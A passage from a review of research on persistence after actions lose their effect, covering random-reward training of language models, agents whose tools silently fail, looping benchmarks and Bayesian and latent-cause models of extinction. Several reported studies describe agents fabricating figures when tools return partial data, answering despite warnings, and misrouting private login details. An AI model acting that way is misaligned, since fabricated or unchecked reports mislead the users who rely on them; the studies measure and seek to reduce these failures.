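Inside the band, random pushes up and down cancel. Above it, clipping removes the upward pushes, so the probability tends to fall back, and below it, clipping removes the downward pushes, so the probability tends to rise. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token whose old probability is 0.85. The top of its band would be 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pulls the token down. The bottom is 0.68, and clipping does push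 the token up if it falls below that. A token that starts at 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6 and can leave it in either direction.

Clipping can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, even when the reward doesn't depend on the answer. A habit component would also strengthen common behaviour, but here the effect comes from an asymmetry in the update rule, which random rewards are enough to trigger. The model doesn't have to wrongly credit answers for rewards that followed them by chance, because clipping would produce the same drift even if those coincidences averaged out.

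When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards no longer produced a robust improvement, and performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance. Their original paper treated clipping as a hypothesis, but the revised version, posted in February 2026, and the *Spurious Rewards* paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning present it as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite with the same model and similar settings. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that it contributes at least 17 times less to an update than the unclipped part does.

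The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs. Under random rewards, the unclipped part changes direction with each update and largely averages out, whereas a bias accumulates. A bias 17 times smaller than the noise would match the accumulated noise after about 290 updates, roughly the length of Shao and colleagues' training. But the true bias may be much smaller than this bound, and the runs that improved without clipping need another explanation in any case.

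Chen and colleagues did find a systematic effect of clipping on the variety of the model's answers. Variety fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve in either case. They argue that strong models benefit from random rewards because less of the signal goes astray. If *n* of *G* attempts are correct, the expected loss compared with correct grading is

expected loss = *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*

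With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, but it is also 1.75 if only two are correct. Under random rewards, the expected push towards correct answers is zero whatever *n* is, so the loss equals the entire signal that correct grading would have provided. It is small for a strong model because few of its answers are wrong. This may help to explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but it does not explain why they improve.

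### Remembered answers

Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen models' training data had included the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of these incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, the Qwen model completed none of the problem statements.

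Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model's performance on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. They concluded that random rewards had helped the model retrieve stored answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis and examines what triggers the retrieval.

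Wu and colleagues combine the contamination and clipping explanations. Memorized answers tend to have high probabilities, which clipping can raise further. In the ten-step arithmetic problems, typical probabilities were around 0.5, where clipping has little effect. The test therefore does not show whether random rewards failed because the answers were new or because the model was less certain of them.

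Part of the apparent gain may also come from how researchers measured the model's starting accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model did much better without its official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's message. Training with random rewards largely raised its accuracy to the level it already reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar concern by comparing accuracies reported in reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with those in official releases and standardised evaluations.

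Chen and colleagues dispute that contamination alone explains the gains. A distilled Llama model, trained to imitate a stronger one, improved with random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much despite probable contamination. But they acknowledge that the models behind the distilled Llama also show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so remembered answers could still explain its improvement.

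### The same rewards, different learners

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against a pure contamination account, because it reports gains on synthetic arithmetic problems. The team studied OLMo-2, whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout its training. At the end of general pre-training, random rewards raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average, compared with 79.5 for correct rewards. At a slightly later checkpoint, after the developers had begun adding more selective, task-focused data, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points.

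The runs behind that average differed widely. Four of the eight rose from 13.5 per cent to between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent. The effect did not last as OLMo-2's training continued. Across 12 checkpoints from this later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the two checkpoints on identical stored answers with identical random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination:

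| Source of the answers | Model in training | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of answers. Random rewards went to the same number of wrong answers for both learners, so Chen and colleagues' account cannot explain this difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that the effect of a random reward depends on what the model has already learned and what the prompt brings out. A later checkpoint trained on meaningless strings of tokens improved its score from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent if the prompt kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without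 the instruction, its score stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent.

They also prove that rewards drawn independently of the answers convey no information about which answers are correct. The proof covers training, but choosing the best of 16 runs by test score reintroduces that information. A random walk with no preferred direction will raise some runs' scores a lot and lower others, so the average scores are better evidence than the best ones. The averages still favour the later checkpoint, but by much less than the 80 per cent run suggests.

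As of October 2026, no single explanation accounts for all of these results. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable grading in this kind of training, calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. It finds agreement that a strong existing tendency in the model can outweigh the reward, and that any reward can appear to help on a benchmark released before the model.

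## Language-model agents whose tools silently do nothing

Developers can also break the link between action and outcome after training, by making a software tool fail while an agent is using it. Because its weights no longer change, a language model can respond to the failure only if something it reads during the task reveals it.

When a tool silently does nothing, evaluations need to measure separately whether the agent notices the failure, whether it changes course, and whether it still completes the task. An agent may notice the failure but have no other way to finish. It may also take a different action without noticing the failure, because its plan already called for that action. A benchmark that records only task completion can't distinguish these cases.

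### Which faults leave an action without effect

Tool faults differ in whether the call still does anything. In the online shop from the first section, they might look like this:

| Fault | Example | Does the call have an effect? | What could reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced error | The refund tool returns "service unavailable" | No | The message |
| Call that changes nothing | The tool reports success but moves no money | No | A later observation, such as the balance |
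| Ignored parameter | A search for late parcels in Leeds returns late parcels everywhere | Yes, but naming the city makes no difference | The same search without the city |
| Well-formed wrong value | The refund goes through, but the tool reports the wrong amount | Yes | A conflict with other information |

A tool call is an action without effect if it returns an error or changes nothing. A call with an ignored parameter is a partial case, because the result doesn't depend on that parameter but the rest of the call still works. A wrong return value is misleading feedback rather than an action without effect. This distinction is less clear when the agent calls a tool only for information, because the returned value is then the intended outcome. Still, experiments on "silent failure" mostly use wrong or incomplete values, so their results may not apply to tools that do nothing.

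### Error messages and wrong values

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading platform. The models came in three pairs, one each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which deliberates at length before answering, and an ordinary one.

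In each faulted trial, Kraishan's software interfered with one tool call. It returned a timeout error, reported the tool as missing, rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or let the call succeed but altered the value that came back. For example, it changed a number by 20 to 60 per cent or dropped an item from a list. Another language model, which was not given information about whether there was a fault, then read the agent's next words and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgements matched a human's in 85.9 per cent of 92 trials.

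Of the 1,920 trials, 1,694 remained after Kraishan excluded those in which the planned fault never occurred:

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Same tool three or more times in a row | Same call, same arguments, three or more times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | – | – |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.1% |
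| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.8% |

Agents reported 91.3 per cent of the faults that came with an error message and 58.8 per cent of the wrong values. The figure for wrong values is inflated, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of the trials where the call had worked. If they are equally prone to such reports when there is a fault, they detected about 44 per cent of the wrong values and 88 per cent of the errors. On the other hand, an agent that noticed a wrong value but didn't mention it was counted as missing it.

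The reasoning models noticed faults less often than the ordinary models they were paired with, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed course more often, by 10.4 points. They recovered about equally often. Kraishan suggests that deliberation helps a model think of alternatives more than it helps it check results. However, an agent counts as changing course if its next action differs in any way from the faulted one, so the higher rate could also come from agents that accepted a wrong value and moved on to the next step of their plan.

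The recovery results also need careful interpretation. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time, and only the missing tool clearly lowered that figure. Wrong values hardly affected it because the underlying call had worked, so an agent could score as recovered and still give the user a wrong number. The missing tool comes closest to a lasting action without effect, and Kraishan describes it as the one fault that no retry can undo. But according to the methods section, each fault occurred once and later calls behaved normally. If that includes the missing tool, some agents may have failed because they believed the message and did not try again.

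In further trials, Kraishan told Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning, to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. The model detected 59.6 per cent of wrong values with this instruction, compared with 60.6 per cent without it. Kraishan tested only one instruction on one model family, but the result suggests that a model told generally to be careful still lacks the comparison it would need to detect a plausible wrong value.

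### Fabricated answers

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often agents make up an answer instead of saying that they cannot complete the task. They gave four models 30 tasks involving real files, databases, a local web server and a command line, and introduced nine kinds of fault. A judge model compared each final answer with the truth. An answer counted as fabricated if it asserted wrong or unsupported values, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

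| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All 2,100 faulted runs | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents fabricated in 38.3 per cent of runs. In one, the agent read half of the rows in a sales file and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars when the true figure was 48,750. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents fabricated in 15.3 per cent of runs and failed honestly in 78.1 per cent. Agents therefore fabricated more often when partial data gave them misleading feedback than when refused access meant their action truly had no effect.

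To test whether the returned content caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the affected call the same and varied only what the call returned. Fabrication occurred in 35.2 per cent of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8 per cent with a valid but empty result, and 16.0 per cent with an explicit refusal. The gap was small for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at 37 against 33 per cent, but DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25 per cent to zero.

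Agents that retried a failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0 per cent of runs, compared with 20.7 per cent for those that retried at most once. Kaynar and colleagues take this as evidence that fabrication comes from failing to notice the fault rather than from repeated failed attempts. But the comparison partly reflects the mix of faults. Calls that return partial data never visibly fail, so all of those runs fall into the low-retry group. In runs where access was refused, fabrication stayed between 11 and 15 per cent however often the agent retried. The experiment that varied the returned content is better evidence for the same conclusion.

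Telling agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent overall. The instruction helped with refused access but not with partial data, where the rate went from 38 to 40 per cent. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning before each action, fabrication rose to 25.6 per cent, but the share of correct answers did not change. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice problems less often, but the experiments are not directly comparable, because Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary ones and counted how often they reported a problem, not how often they fabricated an answer.

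### Services that ignore part of a request

The faults in these two experiments were artificial, but commercial services produce silent failures of their own. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four requests to a service that searches for people by seniority and company size. The service expects "vp" for vice presidents and a comma in the size range. It reported success every time:

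| Seniority requested | Company size requested | Records found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | None | 160,884 |

The service ignored the size range when it was written with a hyphen instead of a comma. The last two rows show this, because the result is the same with the badly formatted range as with no range. An agent could run this small contingency test with one extra call. The zero in the second row is a different fault. The unfamiliar term did affect the result, but the zero misleadingly suggests that no vice presidents exist.

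Li and colleagues then sent 219 slightly wrong requests to services from 27 companies. When a machine-readable description of the service defined the permitted values, the request returned an explicit error in all 111 cases. When only an English sentence described them, the request failed silently in 44 of 61 cases, not counting those the service interpreted correctly. Nearly all the explicit errors came from Monid, an intermediary that checked requests before passing them on, so they do not show that the companies' own services handle bad requests better. Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid.

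Li and colleagues also gave twelve models ordinary questions to answer with such services. In 94 runs, the agent ended up with an empty result because it had used a term the service did not recognise. They report that agents detected the failure in 12 per cent of these runs, but they counted a failure as detected only if the agent tried another value. Some of the agents that hedged their answers may also have suspected a problem. The 11 agents that tried again found no records, because they tried synonyms such as "security" and "infosec", none of which the service accepted. In 41 per cent of the runs, the agent told the user that there were no matching records, and in 12 per cent it invented a figure.

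Those runs tested misleading empty results. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested ignored filters in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. Of 15 public research services, ten ignored at least one plausibly misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which in one case was 691 times too large. They then gave agents documentation for nine real services with one filter name slightly wrong. Seven openly available models reported a wrong count in 89.8 per cent of runs, although they were correct in 92.1 per cent with the right documentation. Three versions of GPT-5.6 were wrong in 57.8 per cent, so the problem is not confined to small or old models.

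### Agents that know and answer anyway

Dip and colleagues also built a test that measures separately whether an agent notices a fault and whether it changes course. Agents had to count the catalogue records that met two or three conditions, but one of six faults, such as an ignored filter or a cap on the total, made the catalogue return a wrong number. The fault recurred on every call, so repeating the query did not help.

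In some runs, the program that handled the agent's tool calls checked each count with extra queries. The number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not should equal the total number of records. If a service ignores the condition, both counts equal the total, so their sum is twice the total. The program then warned the agent that the result had failed the check. In another version, the instructions also allowed the agent to answer that it could not determine the count.

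| Model | Correct with no fault | Wrong with a fault | Wrong after a warning | Wrong after a warning, with permission not to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven open models | 84.9% | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.6% | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.1% | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.7% | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% |

The open models noticed the warning but barely changed their answers. Their average stated confidence was 1.00 in fault-free runs and 0.43 after a warning, and 40 per cent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Since permission to withhold an answer made such a large difference, much of their persistence seems to come from an assumption that they must give a number.

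GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate model on fault-free tasks and the most often wrong when there were faults, but it responded best to a warning. Its main difficulty was detecting the faults. When the researchers told it to run the consistency check itself, its wrong answers fell to 2.5 per cent, so a specific check can succeed where Kraishan's general one failed. However, its accuracy on fault-free tasks also fell, from 98.6 to 29.2 per cent, which Dip and colleagues suggest is because it mostly refused to answer. The GPT-5.6 results come from one company's internal platform, and the company does not allow the researchers to release the logs.

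In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) confirmed 91 silent failures across 15 scientific databases that agents reach through ToolUniverse, a shared collection of tools. Most of the failures began before the agent read anything. The researchers traced 52 to the databases' programming interfaces and 25 to the wrappers, the code that connects those interfaces to the agent. The most common problem was missing data, and most cases involved incomplete or misleading information rather than a call that did nothing. The researchers tested for defects they already suspected, so these numbers do not show how often ordinary requests fail.

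### Repetition when nothing reveals the failure

A rat can press a dead lever again a second later, but a language-model agent that receives a plausible result usually has no reason to repeat the call. Silent failures therefore seldom lead to repetition within a task. When Kaynar and colleagues damaged or truncated the data a tool returned, agents in 554 of 609 runs repeated the affected call at most once. After a tool returned a wrong value in Kraishan's trials, agents made the same call with the same arguments three times in a row in only 0.8 per cent of cases. They called the same tool three times with changing arguments much more often, but some of those calls may have been ordinary work, and Kraishan gives no figure for fault-free trials.

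In these cases, the agent errs by carrying on with its plan as if the call had worked. To test for persistence in the animal researchers' sense, an experimenter would have to give the agent many occasions to use the same ineffective tool. In the online shop, for example, the refund tool could stop moving money while complaints kept arriving, some from customers who had already complained. The experimenter could then count how many refunds the agent attempts before it stops relying on the tool. None of the studies above did this. The faults in Dip and colleagues' catalogue are persistent, but the researchers reset the services before each task.

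### Repetition when the evidence is in view

Sometimes an agent gets no error message but can still see that its action did nothing. In one example from *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025), an agent has to send two colleagues their private login details. After writing to Mike, it tries to open a chat with Mark, but the click has no effect and the screen still shows the chat with Mike. The agent assumes that it has switched chats and sends Mark's details to Mike.

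To study such moments repeatedly, Zhang and colleagues saved everything an agent had seen just before a critical decision and asked different models for the next action. One group of cases showed an environment that had not changed as the agent expected. Another showed a history of repeated actions from which the agent should have moved on to something else. A judge model marked an action as a hallucination if it clearly conflicted with the information in front of the agent:

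| Model | Environment did not change as expected | Repetitive history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.0% | 22.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.9% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.4% | 59.1% |

The researchers chose moments when agents tend to go wrong, so the error rates don't represent everyday use. The judge agreed with human ratings in only about three-quarters of a sample of 160 cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

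*TIDE* (2026) measures repetition over whole tasks with a loop ratio, the share of an agent's actions that repeat a fruitless cycle it has just completed. A cycle is any sequence of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, including a single action that changes nothing. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions, five of which are consecutive attempts to walk through the same wall. The first attempt completes a cycle and the other four repeat it, so the loop ratio is 4/20, or 20 per cent.

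The researchers tested 17 models in five environments. The table shows results for seven of the models in three of the environments: FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes; Sudoku, a number puzzle; and WebShop, a simulated online store.

| Model | FrozenLake | Sudoku | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3% | 15.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0% | 22.5% | 36.7% |
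| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 9.5% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The strongest models hardly looped, so the high rates of some small models are weak evidence of how the strongest ones behave. *TIDE* also claims that larger models within a family consistently loop less, but its own figures include exceptions. On FrozenLake, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model looped more than the 4-billion one. A low loop ratio also doesn't mean that an agent is adapting well. Llama-3.1-8B had a ratio of 5.4 per cent on FrozenLake but solved only 12 per cent of the puzzles.

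These ratios measure persistence in useless actions, but no one had removed an effect that the actions once had. A wall in a grid game, for example, never let the agent through. The same applies to *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which defines a loop as a tool call that exactly repeats an earlier one and returns the same result. In its example, an agent counting clusters of online servers searches for an unvisited server but fails to mark the one it finds as visited, so each new search returns the same server. The tool works correctly, but repeating the call gives the agent no new information.

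On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped at least once in 29.0 per cent of tasks when it could read its full history. The figure rose to 57.3 per cent when it worked from summaries of earlier steps, which agents on long tasks often need because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Gemini models also looped more with summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least with its full history but had the largest relative increase, to 2.9 times its original rate. Looping is therefore not limited to small models. These percentages count tasks, so they are not comparable with *TIDE*'s, which count actions.

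To test whether forgetting causes loops, Chen and colleagues took 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs and made two versions of the history at each, one with the record of the latest tool call and one without it. The model immediately repeated that call in 3.3 per cent of samples with the record and 48.8 per cent without it. For a model with frozen weights, this is direct evidence that stopping depends on what remains in its input. But forgetting does not explain every loop. Even with summaries, in a quarter of runs the model repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its input. When the researchers blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead, the model kept proposing them in 71.3 per cent of tasks, about as often as without the block.

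Runs with loops failed more often in all six models the researchers compared. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the failure rates were 48 per cent with loops and 12 per cent without. Harder tasks may cause both the loops and the failures, so a better test is to remove the loops. Chen and colleagues paired each repeated call in the agent's own runs with the next different action that was not a repeat, and trained the model to prefer that action. The share of Qwen3-8B's tasks with loops fell from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent, and the average number of steps fell from 15.0 to 4.7, but its success rate rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent. The repeated calls mostly wasted this smaller model's steps and were not the main reason it failed. For Qwen3-32B, the share of tasks with loops fell from 38.5 to 12.9 per cent, and the success rate rose more, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

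## Persistence when the agent has not allowed for the break

An agent can also persist because its beliefs about the environment don't account for the change. It chooses sensibly given those beliefs, but they were true only before the break. This can happen even if the agent has no habit component and has not mistakenly credited a useless action.

An agent's beliefs can go out of date in this way for several reasons. Its observations may not reveal the change. It may see evidence of a change but consider one so unlikely that it attributes the evidence to bad luck. Or it may think a change is possible but not worth checking for.

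When the refund tool reports success without moving money, the agent cannot see the change, so even a perfect reasoner would keep issuing refunds until other evidence arrived. But language-model agents also miss many tool faults that are visible in their inputs, so invisibility explains only some of their failures.

### How many failures should change an agent's mind?

When failures are visible, Bayes' rule gives the number an agent should need before it concludes that something has changed. Take an invented case in which a working tool succeeds with probability *w* and a broken one never does. After *n* failures in a row,

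odds that the tool is broken = prior odds × [1/(1 − *w*)]^*n*

The prior odds express how likely the agent thought a break was before the first failure. A prior of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19. If the tool normally works 95 per cent of the time, each failure multiplies the odds by 20, so two failures raise the probability of a break to about 95 per cent. If it normally works 30 per cent of the time, each failure multiplies the odds by only 1.43, so five failures raise the probability to about 24 per cent and ten to about 65 per cent.

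The last two columns of the table compare two agents that gain 1 point for each success and lose 0.1 for every attempt. The Bayesian agent stops when the next attempt has a negative expected value under its beliefs. The value learner from the earlier worked example stops when its estimate falls below zero.

| Success rate of the working tool | Probability of a break after 2 failures | After 5 | After 10 | Bayesian agent stops after | Value learner stops after |
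|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 2 failures | 22 failures |
| 50% | 17% | 63% | 98% | 7 failures | 16 failures |
| 30% | 10% | 24% | 65% | 11 failures | 11 failures |

An agent that calls an unreliable tool ten times without success may therefore be acting reasonably, but ten failed calls to a previously reliable tool need another explanation. The Bayesian agent gives up soonest on a tool that nearly always worked, because failure is then strong evidence of a break, whereas the value learner keeps calling that tool longest, because its estimate of the tool's value has further to fall.

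The calculation assumes that a working tool's failures are independent. If the server sometimes goes down for an hour, ten failures within a minute provide little more evidence than one, and it makes sense to try again later.

### Intermittent reward and latent causes

Like the Bayesian agent, animals take longer to stop responding if reward came only some of the time during training. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. A theory in which each reward simply strengthens the response predicts the opposite. A common explanation is that the end of intermittent reward is harder to tell from an ordinary unlucky run.

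Latent-cause theories describe how an animal might decide that conditions have changed. A latent cause is a hidden condition, such as "training" or "extinction", that determines which events tend to occur together. Gershman, Blei and Niv, in *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (2010), propose that an animal groups its experiences by their likely cause. After *t* trials, it expects the next one to come from an entirely new cause with probability

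α/(*t* + α)

and otherwise favours the causes it has met most often. The parameter α sets how readily the animal expects something new, and most of their simulations use 0.1. After 20 rewarded trials with a tone in one box, the prior probability of a new cause is about 0.5 per cent. If the animal has put all 20 trials down to one cause, their equations imply that a single unrewarded tone raises this to about 1 per cent. If the unrewarded tone comes in a different box, the figure is about 18 per cent.

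An animal with an α of zero cannot infer a new cause, so it averages over all its experience. After 20 rewarded trials, its expectation of reward drops below one half only at the 21st unrewarded trial, and after 200 rewarded trials, only at the 201st. Its persistence therefore grows with training. Habit components and saturated policies also produce this effect, but this animal has neither.

If the animal does infer a new cause, it keeps what it learned about the old one. This explains why rats that have stopped responding in one box start again when they return to the box where they were trained. It also explains why fear returned after ordinary extinction but not after a gradual procedure. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* reports this result from experiments that gradually weakened the link between a tone and a shock. On the latent-cause account, the animal infers a new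 cause when the change is abrupt and revises the old cause when the change is gradual.

The theory needs an addition to explain the effect of intermittent reward. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that their basic model fails to reproduce the effect because it does not represent how often rewards arrive, but adding a cue for the reward rate was enough. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* (Cochran and Cisler, 2019) reproduces the effect with a model that estimates how much rewards normally vary. When rewards have been irregular, this estimate is large, and a missing reward is weaker evidence of a change.

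A recent paper, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, reports a form of extinction that erases the original memory, which latent-cause models do not explain. Its results fit simulations of ANCCR, the rival account of dopamine described earlier.

### A change that is not worth testing

Under free outcomes, an agent has to stop acting to discover the change, and this can cost more than it gains.

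In the earlier worked example, a press was worth 0.4 points and a wait nothing, until free outcomes raised the value of a wait to 0.5. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that free outcomes have begun. If they have not, one experimental wait costs it 0.4 points. If they have, the wait earns 0.1 points more than a press on average and has an even chance of revealing the change. The agent can then gain 0.1 points on each of the *N* remaining steps by no longer pressing:

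expected gain from one wait = 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × *N*) − 0.95 × 0.4

This is positive only if more than 150 steps remain, so an agent with 100 steps left should keep pressing even if free outcomes have begun. The value learner that never waits also keeps pressing, but it does so because it never explores, without weighing whether exploring is worthwhile.

Silent tool failures pose the same choice. Looking up the customer's balance after every refund is worthwhile only if the probability of a fault, multiplied by the loss that the check would prevent, outweighs the effort of looking. This version of the explanation predicts that persistence should end when checking takes little enough effort or the task is long enough. The explanation does not apply when an action visibly stops working, because every further attempt then tests whether the action works.

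### Do language models judge contingency correctly?

An agent with a sensible prior will still go wrong if it misreads the evidence. Experiments on contingency judgment test language models for this error by showing them the data directly.

Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, adapted a standard psychology task. They generated 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patient records with zero contingency, meaning that patients recovered at the same rate with or without the treatment. In their example, 40 of 100 patients who took a pill recovered, as did 40 of 100 who did not. They asked three models to rate the treatment from 0 to 100, describing 0 as "non-effective", 50 as "quite effective" and 100 as "totally effective", and to give only a number. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, repeated the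 task with ten answers per list.

| Model | Mean rating, 2024 | Ratings of exactly 0, 2024 | Mean rating, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.2 | None | 75.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5 | 12.1% | 40.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.8 | 28.5% | 33.1 |

Both papers treat any rating above zero as a sign of bias, which is too strict. With 50 treated and 50 untreated patients and a recovery rate of 40 per cent in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends about 19 percentage points either way. With ten patients in each group, it extends about 43, so a careful reader who thought the medicine might work would not answer exactly zero in either case. The scale also has no neutral midpoint, so a model that answers 50 to express uncertainty has rated the medicine quite effective.

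These objections do not justify an average rating of 75. Prior knowledge of real medicines does not explain the ratings either, since the models rated invented treatments no lower than established ones. The 2025 paper found a slight tendency to rate the invented treatments higher. But all three models date from 2024, and the prompt prevented them from working through the numbers in writing.

The comparison with people is weak. The 2024 paper likens the ratings to human results, but neither study tested people, and the 2025 paper concludes that differences in method rule out a fair comparison with published human data. A separate task in the 2024 paper, in which the models wrote news headlines about spurious correlations, allows a better comparison. When posing as journalists, the models implied causation in 17.5 to 35.4 per cent of headlines, compared with 22 per cent in an earlier study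 of press releases written by people.

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models and 100 people per task. Two of the tasks asked for a choice instead of a rating. In one, participants read about two communities and picked a teammate from one of them. The larger community had 18 good and 8 bad acts and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad, so the proportions were equal. People chose the smaller community 46 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 15 per cent for the models and 12 per cent for GPT-5.2, the newest model. In a similar choice between two companies, the averages were 40 per cent for people and 31 per cent for the models.

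Mai and colleagues interpret this as an illusory link between the larger group and good behaviour, but preferring the larger group is not clearly a mistake, because there is more evidence of its good record. A Bayesian who starts with no opinion would estimate the share of good acts at 67.9 per cent for the larger group and 66.7 per cent for the smaller one.

A control experiment with four models gives better evidence of bias. Mai and colleagues lowered the larger community's record to 16 good acts and 8 bad ones, so that the smaller community had a slightly better record. The models still chose the smaller community only 22 to 35 per cent of the time. When the communities were equal in size, the models mostly preferred the one with the better record, so they can use proportions. However, a cautious chooser without this bias might also prefer the community it knows more about.

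None of these experiments tested what a model does when its own action stops working. The models read a finished record, so they did not decide who got the medicine, see the results arrive one at a time or lose anything by giving useless doses. Judgment and behaviour can also diverge, as they did in Vaghi and colleagues' patients and in the open models that Dip and colleagues tested. A rating can help establish what an agent believes, but the experimenter still has to show that the belief guides its actions.

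### Agents that represent their own influence

Some researchers have tried to make agents represent what they control. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, defined the contingent region of a video game as the set of pixels whose next colour depends on the agent's next action. They returned their emulator to a saved moment to try different actions from the same point and compare the resulting screens. They then trained a program to recognise such regions, used it to track the player's character, and gave the character's location to a SARSA learner as extra information. Across 46 games not used for development, the extra information significantly improved one type of agent in 17 games and worsened it in 7, while it improved another type in 22 and worsened it in 6.

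This program recognises controllable regions by their appearance. If someone disconnected the joystick, the character would look the same at first, and the program would still mark it as under the agent's control. The agent's representation of its influence would then omit the break.

Xu and Triesch (2025), in *From Kicking to Causality*, keep updating the representation and use influence itself as the reward. Their Causal Action Influence Score is

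*C*(*h* | *a*) = *W*(*p*(*h* | *a*), *p*(*h*))

*h* is what the agent sees next, *p*(*h* | *a*) is its distribution after action *a*, and *p*(*h*) is its distribution across all the agent's actions. *W* is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. If the action makes no difference, the distributions are identical and the score is zero.

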